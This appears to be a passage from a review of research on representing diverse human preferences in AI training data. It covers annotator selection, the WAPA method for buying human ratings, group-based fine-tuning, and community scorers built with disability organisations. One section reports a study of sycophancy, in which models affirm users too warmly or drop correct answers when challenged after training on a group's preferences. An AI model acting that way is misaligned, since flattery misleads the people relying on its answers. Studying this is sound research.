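| Dataset and task | Average ratings per item | Saved by asking everyone about chosen items | Saved by choosing one person at a time |
|---|---|---|---|
| DICES-990, safety | 73 | 0.1% | 30–38% |
| Tweets, whether they express care | 4 | 0.2–13% | 0.4–6% |
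| Social media comments, dehumanizing language | 3 | 25–60% | 3–63% |

Choosing which person to ask clearly helped only on DICES-990. This is because the method, when simulated, can choose only among people who have already rated the item. The 73 raters per item in DICES-990 give it a real choice, but when an item has only three or four, it soon has to take whoever is left.

On DICES-990, the best strategy also helped the tenth of annotators whose ratings the model predicted worst. Their average F1 was 18.4, compared with 12.3 for a model trained on every rating. A score of 18.4 is still very low, and for the comments about dehumanizing language, the average F1 for the worst-predicted tenth was zero under every approach.

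Most of the saving on DICES-990 seems to have come from collecting ratings one at a time rather than from choosing the right annotator. Choosing annotators at random still saved 37%, and the model predicted the distribution of answers almost as accurately as under the best strategy. Choosing which conversations to rate also made little difference, because each round was large enough to include all of the roughly 800 training conversations.

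In Wang and Plank's preliminary tests, by contrast, asking every available annotator about a few texts worked better than asking one annotator about many. The two results are compatible if the first few ratings of an item reveal more than later ones. A sixth rating of a tweet may reveal a view that the first five missed, but the seventy-third rating of a conversation rarely will.

### Buying human ratings where AI guesses badly

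AI predictions cost much less than human ratings, so a developer might pay people to rate some comparisons and use a model to predict the rest. The predictions will be more accurate for some people than for others. *Who Should We Listen to More?* (Ding, Gao and colleagues, 2026) proposes Welfare-Aware Preference Acquisition (WAPA), a method for dividing a fixed number of human ratings among people that takes these differences into account.

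Suppose each person has $M$ comparisons between two replies. Let $\hat p_{ij}$ be the model's predicted probability that person $i$ prefers the first reply in comparison $j$, and let $Y_{ij}$ be 1 if they do and 0 if they don't. Ding and colleagues define the person's utility as

$$U_i = 1 - \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j \text{ not bought}} \operatorname{E}\left[(\hat p_{ij} - Y_{ij})^2\right]$$

Utility here means how accurately the data represent a person's preferences, not how happy the person is. A comparison the person has rated adds no error. If someone has ten comparisons with an expected error of 0.25 each, their utility is 0.75. After the developer buys ratings for four of them, their utility rises to 0.85.

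The method combines these utilities into a measure of social welfare:

$$J = \sum_i w_i\,\frac{(U_i + \varepsilon)^\rho}{\rho}$$

The weight $w_i$ lets the developer favour some people. A tutoring company, for example, might double the weight of users who like to be guided through a problem. The constant $\varepsilon$, which is 0.5 in the experiments, keeps the terms from becoming extreme. The exponent $\rho$ controls how much the developer favours people whom the data represent badly. At $\rho = 1$, equal improvements count equally for people with the same weight. At lower values, an improvement counts for more when the person's utility is low. At $\rho = 0$, a logarithm replaces the fraction. If $\rho$ is low enough, the best plan is generally the one that does most for the worst-represented person, whatever the weights.

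Nobody knows the model's error on a comparison before the person has rated it. WAPA therefore uses the average prediction of three larger models, $\mu_{ij}$, as an estimate of the true probability. The expected error, which serves as the comparison's score, is

$$s_{ij} = \mu_{ij}(1-\hat p_{ij})^2 + (1-\mu_{ij})\hat p_{ij}^2 = (\hat p_{ij}-\mu_{ij})^2 + \mu_{ij}(1-\mu_{ij})$$

The first term on the right is the gap between the model's prediction and the estimate, and the second is the uncertainty that remains even if the prediction is correct.

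| AI-predicted probability | Estimated true probability | Gap term | Uncertainty term | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.64 | 0.09 | 0.73 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The method is greedy, which means that it takes the best available step each time without planning ahead. It buys the rating with the largest estimated gain in welfare, updates that person's utility, and repeats until the money runs out. The gain is roughly

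$$\frac{s_{ij}}{M} \times w_i \times (U_i + \varepsilon)^{\rho-1}$$

With $\rho = -5$, a rating from someone with a utility of 0.6 counts about four times as much as a rating with the same score from someone with a utility of 0.9.

Ding and colleagues prove that this greedy method finds the best overall plan, which greedy methods often miss. Each further rating from the same person brings a smaller gain, because the method picks the highest-scoring comparisons first and the person's utility rises, so taking the largest gain never rules out a better combination later. The proof concerns the estimated welfare, so it does not guarantee a good result if the three larger models are wrong about people.

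### What WAPA achieved

Most of the experiments used *Roleplay*, a dataset of written profiles of fictional people, called personas. A language model predicted which reply each persona would prefer, so the results show how well WAPA recovers that model's predictions.

In the four main collections of personas, the team collected ratings for 20% of the comparisons. With WAPA, average utility rose from between 81% and 82% to about 90%, compared with about 85% when the comparisons were chosen at random. Some of the rise is automatic because every comparison with collected ratings counts as perfect. Collecting ratings for a random fifth of the comparisons therefore removes about a fifth of the error, while WAPA removed about 46%.

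Ding and colleagues also used answers from 3,130 real respondents in *OpinionQA*, the set of US opinion polls. With equal weights and $\rho = 1$, WAPA's average utility was about 3.5 percentage points higher than the best competing method's in each of four regions. But they did not train a model on these answers, so the results do not show whether the better data would lead to a better chatbot.

It did train models on the *Roleplay* data. With a fifth of the human ratings, WAPA achieved 75% to 86% of the average improvement from a full set of ratings, compared with 50% to 59% for the next-best method. This difference was only 0.3 to 0.5 percentage points of utility. In a small test, 13 people ranked WAPA's written replies about as highly as those of a model trained on every rating. But they were judging what would suit a fictional persona rather than what they wanted themselves.

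Changing whom the method favoured had a large effect on the data but almost no effect on the trained models. With $\rho = 1$, doubling the weight of a randomly chosen tenth of the personas gave them more than a third of the ratings and raised their utility by 9 to 10 points. Yet across four combinations of weights and $\rho$, each measure of how well the models predicted the training personas' preferences varied by at most 0.13 points in the two collections tested. A developer who gives a neglected group extra weight may therefore improve the group's data without noticeably improving how the chatbot treats its members.

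### When one answer does not settle the matter

A score of 0.25 for an even split can mean two things. The larger models may predict an even split for someone who has a firm view, in which case one rating removes all the error. Or the person may waver and be equally likely to give either answer, as the models predict, in which case a rating records only the answer they happened to give that time.

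Ding and colleagues point out that the rating adds information about that comparison even when the model's probability was already correct. This is true if the goal is to fill in a fixed dataset. But if the goal is to represent what a person would say on another day, recording the answer as certain can make the data worse.

The size of the problem follows from the same repeated answers that separate disagreement from instability. (This calculation extends Ding and colleagues' method and is not part of it.) Let $d$ be the chance that the person would give a different answer next time. The recorded answer then has an error of 1 if the answer changes and 0 if it doesn't, so its expected error is $d$. Before the purchase, the expected error was $s$. The real gain is therefore

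$$s - d$$

| Prediction and estimate | Person | Score, $s$ | Chance of a changed answer, $d$ | Real gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0.5 | Has a firm view that the models can't guess | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | Answers at random | 0.25 | 0.50 | −0.25 |
| 0.1 and 0.9 | Picks the first reply nine times in ten | 0.73 | 0.18 | 0.55 |
| 0.9 and 0.9 | Picks the first reply nine times in ten | 0.09 | 0.18 | −0.09 |

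For someone who answers at random, collecting a rating doubles the error from 0.25 to 0.50. WAPA would still collect that rating before one for a comparison with a score of 0.09, and would count the result as an improvement. The *Roleplay* experiments could not reveal this problem because each persona has one fixed answer to each comparison.

Real people probably fall between these extremes. On the divisive kidney scenarios, annotators departed from their usual answer roughly 12% of the time, which implies that two answers from the same annotator to the same scenario would differ about 21% of the time. A score of 0.25 would then reflect a real gain of only about 0.04. The rating would still help, but a developer who knew this might prefer to spend the money elsewhere.

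One remedy is to repeat a small random sample of comparisons, estimate $d$ for each type of scenario, and subtract it from the score. Another is to record a wavering person's answer as a probability, such as 0.8, instead of a certainty. This would prevent the harm to the data, but the developer would still have paid for a rating that carried little information.

Other methods that select for uncertainty have a similar weakness. In ACTOR, individual entropy is highest for annotators whose answers the model cannot predict, and those who click at random are the hardest to predict. Strategies that select unusual annotators can also treat carelessness as a minority view. Van der Meer and colleagues acknowledge that trying to collect every possible label evenly can make the data too sensitive to noise and to very small minorities.

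### How contested scenarios exaggerate a group's divisions

Developers have good reasons to concentrate on scenarios that divide people, because another rating adds little information when raters already agree, for example, that a question about the weather is harmless. But if a developer collects only contested scenarios and then reports how much a group disagrees, the group will look more divided than it is.

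Suppose there are 1,000 possible scenarios. Two members of a group would disagree 50% of the time on 100 of them and 10% of the time on the other 900, which averages to 14% across all the scenarios. A developer who collects the 100 contested scenarios and 100 of the others will find disagreement 30% of the time, and one who collects only the contested ones will find it 50% of the time.

Several datasets, including DICES-350, DIVE and PluriHarms, favour difficult cases. In the survey that preceded *Community Alignment*, Zhang and colleagues favoured value dimensions that had divided people in a smaller study, and sets of replies that were clearly distinct. They then chose the dataset's types of request partly by where preferences had varied most in the survey. But when generating prompts, they excluded politics, hate speech and human rights, where people might disagree even more.

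Leaving out the default replies had a similar effect on the survey. Americans picked the default 61% of the time, compared with the 25% expected if they had chosen at random among the four options, which indicates substantial agreement. The main analysis covers only the choices people made when they did not pick the default. When Zhang and colleagues included the default choices, people's scores shifted towards self-expression in every country, although many still leaned towards survival values and opinion on the traditional dimension remained evenly balanced. They had a sensible reason to exclude the default, because it usually expressed self-expression or secular-rational values and so gave those values two of the four options. But a reader who wants to know how often people would be content with an ordinary reply needs the full results.

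The choice of annotators can exaggerate division in the same way. Suppose 80% of annotators would call a conversation safe. If a developer, wanting to hear both sides, collects five ratings from each side, the data will show an even split. Van der Meer and colleagues saw something like this in DICES-990. They sorted conversations into low, medium and high disagreement and checked whether the ratings collected so far put each conversation in the right category. Near the end of the process, choosing annotators at random put 64% of conversations in the right category. Choosing the most unusual annotator put only 17% in the right category, because it made many conversations look more divided than they were. Early on, when there were few ratings, choosing the most unusual annotator had been slightly more accurate than choosing at random.

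Chance adds to the problem when developers use a first round of ratings to decide which scenarios are contested. If 80% of a group would call a reply safe, five ratings will split three to two about a quarter of the time. A developer who selects that reply as contested and keeps those five ratings in the final data will overstate how divided the group is.

Selecting scenarios by their ratings can also create apparent differences between demographic groups. Suppose men and women are both evenly split on each of 1,000 scenarios, so the two groups do not differ. With ratings from ten men and ten women, about 115 of the scenarios would show a gap of at least 40 percentage points by chance. A developer who kept only those scenarios would seem to have found over a hundred differences in values between men and women. New ratings of the same scenarios would show no difference on average, so developers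 should not measure group differences with the same ratings they used to select the scenarios.

Weighting can correct for deliberate oversampling if the developer records how likely each scenario was to be chosen. In the example with 1,000 scenarios, each of the 100 less contested ones represents nine, so giving it nine times the weight brings the estimate back to 14%. This works only if the developer collects some ordinary scenarios, because weighting can't account for scenarios that had no chance of being chosen. The developer also has to decide what the full set of scenarios is. The estimate of how divided Catholics are would differ between conversations that users actually have with a chatbot and a list of moral dilemmas written by researchers.

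## Training and scoring models on a group's ratings

Developers can train a model on a group's ratings or score a model against them. Either way, they have to turn many conflicting ratings into one target, and how they do this can matter more than whose ratings they use.

### Whose ratings, and how researchers process them

Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety*, asked 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to judge chatbot replies to prompts about gender. Each annotator rated five replies for toxicity, stereotypical bias, emotional awareness, sensitivity and helpfulness, for a total of 27,375 ratings. The replies varied widely because they came from an uncensored model that was sometimes instructed to answer as an empathetic person or as a believer in patriarchy.

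The table shows the statistically significant differences between groups. An odds ratio above 1 means that the group tended to give higher ratings than the comparison group. The last column converts each ratio into the share of the group that would agree that a reply had the quality in question if 40% of the comparison group agreed.

| Group | Comparison group | Quality | Odds ratio | Share of the group that would agree |
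|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | Women | Toxic | 0.82 | 35% |
| Men | Women | Stereotypically biased | 0.79 | 35% |
| Conservatives | Liberals | Emotionally aware | 1.27 | 46% |
| Conservatives | Liberals | Sensitive | 1.28 | 46% |
| Black | White | Emotionally aware | 1.44 | 49% |
| Black | White | Sensitive | 1.58 | 51% |
| Aged 51–60 | Aged 18–30 | Helpful | 0.59 | 28% |

The 18% in the first row is a reduction in odds, although Ali and colleagues describe it as men rating replies 18% less toxic than women did. In the example, the share who call a reply toxic falls by about five percentage points. Members of each group also disagreed among themselves. On toxicity, Krippendorff's alpha was 0.38 for both women and men, and it ranged from 0.33 (conservatives) to 0.44 (Black annotators) in the other groups tested.

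The team then used direct preference optimization (DPO) to fine-tune seven models of 1 to 14 billion parameters on one group's ratings at a time. In further experiments, they pooled everyone's ratings and varied the rating scale, the treatment of disagreement and the training method. The alternative to DPO was GRPO, which rewards a reply for scoring better than other replies to the same prompt. GPT-4o-mini scored the toxicity of the trained models' replies from 0 to 1.

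| Comparison | Difference in toxicity |
|---|---|
| Women's ratings instead of men's | −0.035 |
| Five-point scale instead of agree or disagree | −0.044 |
| Every rating instead of the majority's | −0.084 |
| DPO instead of GRPO | −0.139 |
| Every rating instead of unanimous ones only | −0.203 |

Models trained on the same people's ratings differed by up to 0.203, almost six times the gap between models trained on women's and men's ratings. On emotional awareness, the choice of annotators mattered about as much as the training method. Models trained on liberals' ratings scored 0.049 higher than those trained on conservatives', and models trained on White annotators' ratings scored 0.046 higher than those trained on Black annotators'. Models trained with DPO scored 0.055 higher than those trained with GRPO.

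Processing the ratings affects the results partly by changing the amount of data. Annotators disagreed about roughly 85% of the replies, so a rule that keeps only unanimous ratings discards most replies. But the amount of data can't explain all of the effect, because averaging and majority voting both leave one rating per reply, yet averaging reduced toxicity by 0.229 compared with the untrained model and majority voting by only 0.158.

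### What a model trained on a group has learned

Black annotators rated the original replies as more emotionally aware than White annotators did, yet the models trained on Black annotators' ratings scored lower on emotional awareness. These results are compatible because DPO learns from the order of the ratings, so an annotator who scores every reply one point higher than other people do has the same effect on the model as they do. More importantly, GPT-4o-mini assigned the final scores. It agreed with two human experts on 85% of a sample of 50 replies, but Ali and colleagues did not ask Black annotators which of the trained models they found more emotionally aware. They might have preferred the one trained on their own ratings, in which case the lower score would reflect a difference between their standard and GPT-4o-mini's.

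For the same reason, the finding that keeping every rating reduces toxicity is encouraging for safety but gives little evidence of how well the model represents annotators. If some annotators think a blunt reply is fine, a model that becomes as mild as possible may represent them worse.

A model trained on women's ratings learns something about how this sample of women ranked these replies, given one scale, one rule for handling disagreement and one training method. Before calling that women's values, a developer would need to show that other reasonable scales, rules and methods produce much the same model. The results with pooled ratings suggest that they would often produce a different one.

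### How a plurality becomes the group's position

*Group Alignment-Induced Sycophancy* (Zhao, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) removes all disagreement within a group from its training data. The team took 1,330 questions from *OpinionQA* and sorted the American respondents into 13 groups by politics, gender, education, income or marital status. A language model rewrote each question as a message to a chatbot and wrote replies arguing for each possible answer. In every training pair, the preferred reply argued for the group's most common answer, and the rejected reply argued for another.

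Suppose a survey asks Catholics whether a chatbot may joke about confession, and 40% say yes, 35% say only if the user is Catholic, and 25% say never. Every training pair then favours "yes", and the other 60% of Catholics only supply answers the model is trained to avoid. A group that split 98–1–1 would also favour "yes" in every pair. Training also pushes the model against a view most of the group holds, since 60% want some limit on these jokes. If three Catholics in a hundred moved from the first answer to the second, the split would be 37–38–25 and every pair would favour "only if the user is Catholic".

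*DVMap* filtered out a group's answers to questions that divided its members. Zhao and colleagues keep those questions but use only the group's most common answer to each. They acknowledge that a model trained on a group in this way "carries its plurality and not its range". There is a reasonable case for the method, because a chatbot that must take a single position will agree with more members if it takes the most common one. That is a reason to choose the most common answer, but it doesn't make that answer the group's view.

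The score has the same limitation as the training pairs. It counts how often the model's favoured answer to a new question matches the group's most common one, so a model that says "yes" about confession jokes gets full marks even though most Catholics disagree with it. Across four base models, DPO raised the average match from 40% to 47%. The gains were uneven, although groups within each comparison had the same number of training pairs:

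| Group | Match before training | Match after DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Democrats | 40% | 53% |
| Republicans | 35% | 42% |
| Women | 39% | 48% |
| Men | 41% | 44% |

### Side effects on sycophancy

Zhao and colleagues suspected that training a model on what a group likes to hear might make it more sycophantic, meaning that it agrees with users too readily. They tested this with seven measures. Three assessed the model's replies to 200 Reddit posts whose authors other users had judged to be in the wrong: how warmly the model affirmed the author, how fully it accepted the author's account, and how much it hedged. The other four measured how the model's answers to factual questions changed when a user suggested an answer or asked "Are you sure?" No prompt stated which group the user belonged to.

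Training could make a model more sycophantic on one measure and less on another. After DPO on Republicans' answers, all four base models affirmed the Reddit authors less. After DPO on Democrats' answers, three of the four affirmed them more, but all four were less likely to abandon a correct answer when challenged. Averaging the seven measures into a single score hid about half of the change because increases and decreases offset each other.

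Some of these changes may not be sycophancy. One man wrote that he had left work for five hours because his grandmother was in hospital, and that his supervisor later accused him of taking advantage. A model trained on Democrats' answers defended him, and one trained on Republicans' answers stressed workplace policy. The difference may reflect different views about work and family rather than different degrees of flattery.

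The training question most similar to this post asked whether people had reduced their working hours to balance work and family. The most common answer was "Yes, I have" among Democrats and "No, I have not" among Republicans. Zhao and colleagues note that similarity doesn't prove this question influenced the replies. But the example shows another way training data can misrepresent a group. The survey asked what people had done, which depends on their jobs and children as well as their values, but the training pairs turned the answers into positions for a chatbot to defend.

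### Why random groups are needed as a control

A model trained on Democrats' answers might behave differently from one trained on Republicans' answers because the parties hold different values, or because any two sets of people will give somewhat different answers. Researchers can separate these explanations by sorting the same respondents into random groups of the same sizes and repeating the whole procedure, much as Orlikowski and colleagues shuffled annotators among groups in 2023.

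If a population splits 40–35–25 among three answers, even two random groups of 200 people will have different most common answers about a third of the time. Zhao and colleagues trained only on questions where the groups being compared did not all share a most common answer. With random groups, this rule would select questions on which the groups differed by chance, and the training pairs would turn each chance difference into a firm disagreement. The resulting models would produce arguments for different positions and might also treat the Reddit authors differently, even though no values distinguished the groups.

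Zhao and colleagues suggest this control but did not run it. Instead, they shuffled the group labels of the finished models and found that three of the seven sycophancy measures varied with the group more consistently than chance would explain. But all four base models learned from the same survey answers, so any quirks in a random group's answers would also recur in all four.

Ali and colleagues' results have a similar weakness. They combined the effects from seven models, but all seven were trained on ratings from the same women and men. If the women in the sample happened to be unusually strict, every model would reflect that strictness.

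There is better evidence that the models learned something about the groups' opinions. On new questions where the groups' most common answers differed, models trained with DPO on a group's ratings picked that group's answer 41% of the time, compared with 28% for models trained on another group in the same comparison. The gap was widest for politics and narrowest for marital status. Accidental differences between random groups would seldom help a model predict answers to new questions, so the political labels almost certainly carry information about opinion. It is still unknown whether they also explain the changes in sycophancy.

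### When a perfect average hides reversed groups

Scoring a model against a whole population avoids treating a group as having one opinion, but it can hide errors about every group, as when a model swapped the shares for Catholics and non-Catholics. In Wu and Bodhwani's hypothetical case, 80% of one group and 20% of an equally large second group prefer answer A, and a model predicts the reverse. Its prediction for the population, 50%, is exactly right, but its prediction for each group is off by 60 percentage points. The errors cancel completely only because the groups are the same size. If the first group made up 70% of the population, the true share would be 62% and the model would predict 38%, so the population score would show an error. Smaller errors in opposite directions can still partly cancel, whatever the groups' sizes.

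Only data on the groups themselves can rule this out. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Demographic Pluralism*, used such data to check a method that predicts how a country will answer a survey question without training on anyone's answers. It works in four steps:

1. A language model picks the relevant attributes. Age and gender always count, and the model can add education, religion or ethnicity.
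2. The method combines these attributes into groups using public statistics, and the model removes combinations that it considers implausible. An average of about 32 groups remain.
3. For each group, the model invents a typical member and up to three opinions that such a person might hold.
4. A model predicts an answer distribution from each opinion. The method averages these predictions within each group and then across groups.

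For a question about Germany's influence in the European Union, for example, the model generated two versions of Pieter, a fictional Belgian Christian with a degree. One thinks Germany has too much influence, and the other thinks it has the right amount. The method therefore does not assume that educated Belgian Christians agree.

### Do human data support the invented perspectives?

Wu and colleagues compared the predictions with answers from Pew surveys and the World Values Survey. They found matching respondents for 78.9% of the groups. The error for these groups was 0.267 with several perspectives and 0.381 with only one (0 means the predicted and actual shares are identical). The country-level improvement therefore did not come only from errors cancelling between groups.

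These data support the average prediction for a group, but not the perspectives used to make it. Nobody asked educated Belgian Christians whether they reason as Pieter does. When the team used a larger model to invent the people and their opinions, the resulting text was substantially different, yet the error across all the survey questions rose only from 0.268 to 0.279. If two different sets of perspectives predict the answers almost equally well, accurate predictions are weak evidence that either set describes what people think.

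Imagining several perspectives could also help simply by spreading out a model's predictions. Suppose again that a group splits 40–35–25. A model that imagines one person may put nearly all the probability on one answer. If it imagines three people who each choose a different answer, the average is 33–33–33, which is much closer to the group's actual split even if their reasons are nonsense. In 57% of the question-country pairs, no answer had more than 60% support, so spreading out the predictions would often help.

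A comparison between versions of the method fits this explanation. The table gives the error of Qwen2.5-7B, one of the four models tested, in predicting answers to the full set of survey questions.

| Version | Error |
|---|---|
| Demographic groups, several perspectives in each | 0.268 |
| Several perspectives, no demographic groups | 0.306 |
| Demographic groups, one perspective in each | 0.385 |

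The methods ranked in the same order for all four models. Using demographic groups improved the predictions only when the method also allowed for disagreement within them. Giving each group a single perspective worked less well than using multiple perspectives without groups. Where a country had a clear majority, the method that combined the two made predictions about as concentrated as those of rival methods, so it does more than spread its guesses evenly.

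Another result suggests that the predictions for individual groups are still unreliable. The method was usually most accurate when it weighted every group equally. If the group predictions were correct, weighting them by accurate population shares would give the best estimate for the country. The population weights were rough because the method assumed that attributes such as religion and education were independent, which may partly explain the result. However, Wu and colleagues also found that predictions tended to be worse for larger groups. They warn against using the method in place of surveys or consultation with the people affected.

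### Using group ratings to audit a model

A developer can find out that a model serves a group's members badly without knowing what the group values. Before any group training, the four models that Zhao and colleagues tested matched Democrats' most common answers more often than Republicans'. After the same amount of training for each party, the gap had roughly doubled, from 6 percentage points to 12. This gap is worth knowing about even if Republicans disagree with one another on most of the questions.

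A gap does not prove unfairness, as Zhao and colleagues point out, because some groups are harder to match. If 90% of one group and 50% of another accept a model's answer, it may look as though the model neglects the second group. But if the second group is evenly split between two answers, no single answer could satisfy more than half of it. A better measure for an audit would compare the answer a model gives, $\hat y$, with the one that the most members would accept:

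$$\text{shortfall}(x, g) = \max_y P(y \mid x, g) - P(\hat y \mid x, g)$$

This measure is an illustration and doesn't come from any of these studies. Both groups in the example have a shortfall of zero. If 30% of a third group accepted the model's answer and 70% preferred another, the shortfall would be 40 percentage points, and the developer should find out why. The calculation uses the distribution of the group's responses, so it doesn't require the members to agree.

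An audit still needs a sound sample and a question that means the same thing to each group. It also needs new ratings, because a model trained on a group's ratings may match those ratings and still do badly with other members of the group. Most importantly, the judges should be members of the group. To audit Ali and colleagues' models, a developer would show Black annotators replies from the model trained on Black annotators' ratings and the model trained on White annotators' ratings, without saying which was which. If most of them preferred the second model's replies, the developer would know that training on their group's ratings had not served them well.

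## Disability organisations that name one member to rate for all

In the studies so far, annotators rated alone and researchers combined their ratings afterwards. In three disability organisations, members instead first discussed how they wanted to be shown, and one person then rated AI-generated images for them all. *Measuring Preferred Representation in AI-generated Images with Community Scorers* (2026) describes the results. Two of the organisations are in Kenya, one for people with vision impairments and one for people of short stature. The third represents people with dwarfism in the United States.

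### Four hundred photographs and one lead

Each organisation first built a community library, using a method that Thieme, Marques and colleagues (2026) developed with them in *Engaging Communities Meaningfully in Defining Disability Representation for AI Image Generation*. A library contains 400 real photographs of the community, each with a written description of what matters in it, sorted into three to five themes that the organisation chose, such as education or employment. The aim is to show good portrayals as well as rule out bad ones. The Kenyan vision-impairment organisation, for instance, wanted pictures of blind people studying and working because many Kenyans see little point in educating them.

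In each organisation, a designated lead volunteered to run this process. One organisation, which represents more than 3,000 learners in 250 Kenyan schools and colleges, held a workshop with 16 visually impaired people and then consulted more than 50 members on trips around the country. After three months, its lead could state what the community wanted a picture to show, which was learners with their hands properly on a device, studying beside sighted classmates and taking part in varied activities. The lead would rate such a picture highly even if the AI had drawn the digital brailler imperfectly.

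The research team then took 100 descriptions from each library and had three image generators illustrate each one. The lead was to rate the 300 images from 1 (very poor) to 5 (very good). Before the rating, the team tried to remove the most offensive pictures, such as those showing people with dwarfism as elves, so the scorer may not recognise images like these.

The leads gave each image one overall rating because, in early trials, they could not consistently say whether a picture that infantilised a disabled person was worse than one that left out the disability, or judge the portrayal separately from the quality of the image. The team uses Coyne's authority model to defend relying on a single annotator, arguing that the lead had earned the right to speak for the community.

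### Training and testing the scorer

A Community Scorer is a small multimodal language model, Phi-4, that the team fine-tuned on one lead's ratings. The model takes an image and its description and gives a rating from 1 to 5. Training makes the model more likely to give the lead's rating. The team trained on 70% of the ratings and used the other 30% to choose the best version.

For the final test, the researchers wrote 40 new prompts for each community, such as "A blind person cooking", and collected ratings of 90 to 120 new images. They measured agreement with Kendall's tau, which looks at pairs of images. If the scorer and the lead put $C$ pairs in the same order and $D$ pairs in opposite orders, and there are no ties, then

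$$\tau = \frac{C - D}{C + D}$$

A tau of 0.50 means that two rankings order 75% of the pairs the same way, and a tau of 0 means that they agree on half. The table compares the scorers with the same model before training and with LLaVAScore, an existing measure of how well an image fits its description.

| Organisation | Community Scorer | Untrained model | LLaVAScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vision impairment, Kenya | 0.22 | −0.05 | 0.15 |
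| Short stature, Kenya | 0.35 | −0.06 | 0.20 |
| Dwarfism, United States | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.34 |

Training clearly helped in all three cases. The scorers' advantage over LLaVAScore was not significant after correction for multiple tests, which weakens the paper's claim that they did significantly better than widely used measures. The scorers were useful as filters, letting through 69% to 90% of the images that the leads had rated 4 or 5, but they also let through 20% to 50% of those rated 1 or 2. The untrained model let through nearly everything.

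The Kenyan vision-impairment lead also re-rated some images six months later. The team compared the two rounds with quadratic weighted kappa, a version of Cohen's kappa that penalises a disagreement by the square of its size. The lead's agreement across the two rounds was 0.54, while the scorer's agreement with the lead on the test images was 0.24. The paper at one point calls the 0.54 human–human agreement, although both rounds came from the same person.

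In several of the changed ratings the team examined, the lead had lowered the score after noticing a flaw the second time, such as a blindfold or an implausible guide dog. The team concludes that the lead's judgement had become more refined, though a few examples cannot rule out ordinary inconsistency. If the team is right, the scorer was trained on ratings that the lead would now correct.

One lead supplied fewer than 300 ratings, and the scorer for that community was unreliable. The paper does not name the community, so readers can't tell which result to discount. If the only person allowed to rate runs out of time, nobody else can make up the shortfall.

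### Whose ratings were in the test?

The same leads rated both the training and the test images, and no other member rated any. The test therefore shows how well each scorer predicts its lead's ratings, but it provides no evidence that other members would rate the images the same way. The paper nevertheless describes its results as agreement with "community ratings".

This gap could be large. Suppose the scorer's ratings have a correlation of 0.5 with the lead's, and the lead's have a correlation of 0.5 with the members' average. The scorer's correlation with the members could then be anywhere in the range

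$$0.5 \times 0.5 \pm \sqrt{(1-0.5^2)(1-0.5^2)} = 0.25 \pm 0.75$$

or from −0.5 to 1. If the scorer reflects the members' views only through the lead, the figure would be 0.25. (These are ordinary correlations, not Kendall's tau.)

The paper sometimes treats a lead as if they were the whole community. Better agreement with the lead was associated with better filtering, but the pattern was less clear for the Kenyan vision-impairment organisation. The paper attributes this to more varied preferences within that community, but one person gave all of that organisation's ratings, so the data cannot show how much its members' preferences vary.

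Group members often disagree when they judge reclaimed slurs, so people with the same disability may also disagree about pictures. To check, thirty members could each rate the same 50 test images. If the consultation worked, the lead's ratings should predict a typical member's ratings better than those of another randomly chosen member would.

A defender of the method could object that this check is misplaced because the lead's job is to apply standards the organisation worked out together, not to predict a poll of its members. On this view, those standards can lead to a verdict that most members would not have reached separately.

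### Three members and two premises

Suppose an organisation agrees that a picture of a blind pupil is good if and only if the pupil is really using the device and the classroom looks inclusive. Three members judge the same picture.

| Member | Is the pupil using the device? | Does the classroom look inclusive? | Is the picture good? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amina | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Brian | Yes | No | No |
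| Chebet | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each member applies the rule correctly, yet a majority says that the picture meets the first condition, a majority says that it meets the second, and a majority says that it isn't good. Philosophers call this the discursive dilemma. *Individual Rationality Needn’t Generalize to Rational Consensus* gives the usual legal version, in which three judges decide whether a defendant broke a contract.

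Pettit, in *Deliberative Democracy and the Discursive Dilemma*, asks what a group should do after it has debated. Its members would reject the picture if they voted directly on the conclusion, but accept it if they voted on the premises and let the conclusion follow.

The problem can also arise in large organisations. If 60% of members accept each premise, and their answers to the two questions are independent, only $0.6 \times 0.6 = 36\%$ accept both. About 71% would have to accept each premise before most members called the picture good.

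A lead who applies priorities agreed in workshops is doing something close to a vote on the premises, whereas a survey of members' overall ratings is a vote on the conclusion. The two could give different results even if the lead understood the members perfectly. To find out whether a mismatch arose this way, researchers would need to compare the lead's judgements on each premise with the members', but the leads gave only overall ratings.

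The real leads weighed several considerations and did not apply a strict rule. If everyone scored each aspect of a picture and added the scores with the same weights, the average of the members' totals would equal the total of their average scores, and the dilemma would disappear. It can return when the organisation needs a yes-or-no decision, such as whether a filter should drop an image for scoring below 4.

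### Is a group's view the sum of its members' views?

On a summative account, a group holds a view if all or most of its members hold it. "Catholics accept jokes about confession" is true if most Catholics accept them. Researchers who average ratings by demographic group usually assume something like this.

The philosopher Margaret Gilbert rejects the summative account. She argues that a group believes something when its members are jointly committed to believing it as a body. A reading group might settle on an interpretation of a poem that none of its members would have chosen alone. Afterwards, a member who contradicts it without adding "personally, I think" gives the others grounds to complain, because one person cannot cancel a joint commitment alone.

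Christian List and Philip Pettit argue for collective attitudes in a different way. *What Precedent Reveals About Group Agency* explains that the discursive dilemma is central to their 2011 case that groups are autonomous from their members. A group that has to act consistently cannot always adopt the majority's answer to every question, so it may reach a position that most members reject. In the example of the three members, though, the organisation's verdict still comes entirely from their votes on the premises.

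For *Terms of Care* (2026), Choksi, Huda and colleagues helped the same three organisations write licences for their photo libraries. The US organisation's licence bans any pharmaceutical use, including medical research, and declares that "we do not wish to be altered or changed". On a summative account, that statement is false if most members would welcome a treatment. On Gilbert's account, it can still be true if the members are jointly committed to it. On List and Pettit's, the verdict depends on whether the organisation's own procedures produced it.

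The project lead chose the wording in a guided session with a researcher. But the lead also said that the organisation had "always stood firm" against requests to use its materials to market treatments, and that history is better evidence of an organisational position than the lead's wording alone.

The evidence needed to support a lead's ratings also depends on the account chosen. If the ratings are meant to summarise what members think, researchers should compare them with members' own ratings. If they are meant to express the organisation's position, researchers should ask who appointed the lead, whether the organisation adopted the ratings, and how members can challenge them.

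### Which groups can hold a position?

*Collective Wisdom*, an essay on how groups combine judgements, requires a group to have an organisational structure before it can form judgements of its own, such as a voting procedure, a deliberation protocol or some other way of making joint declarations. An expert panel has such a structure, unlike a random crowd of pedestrians.

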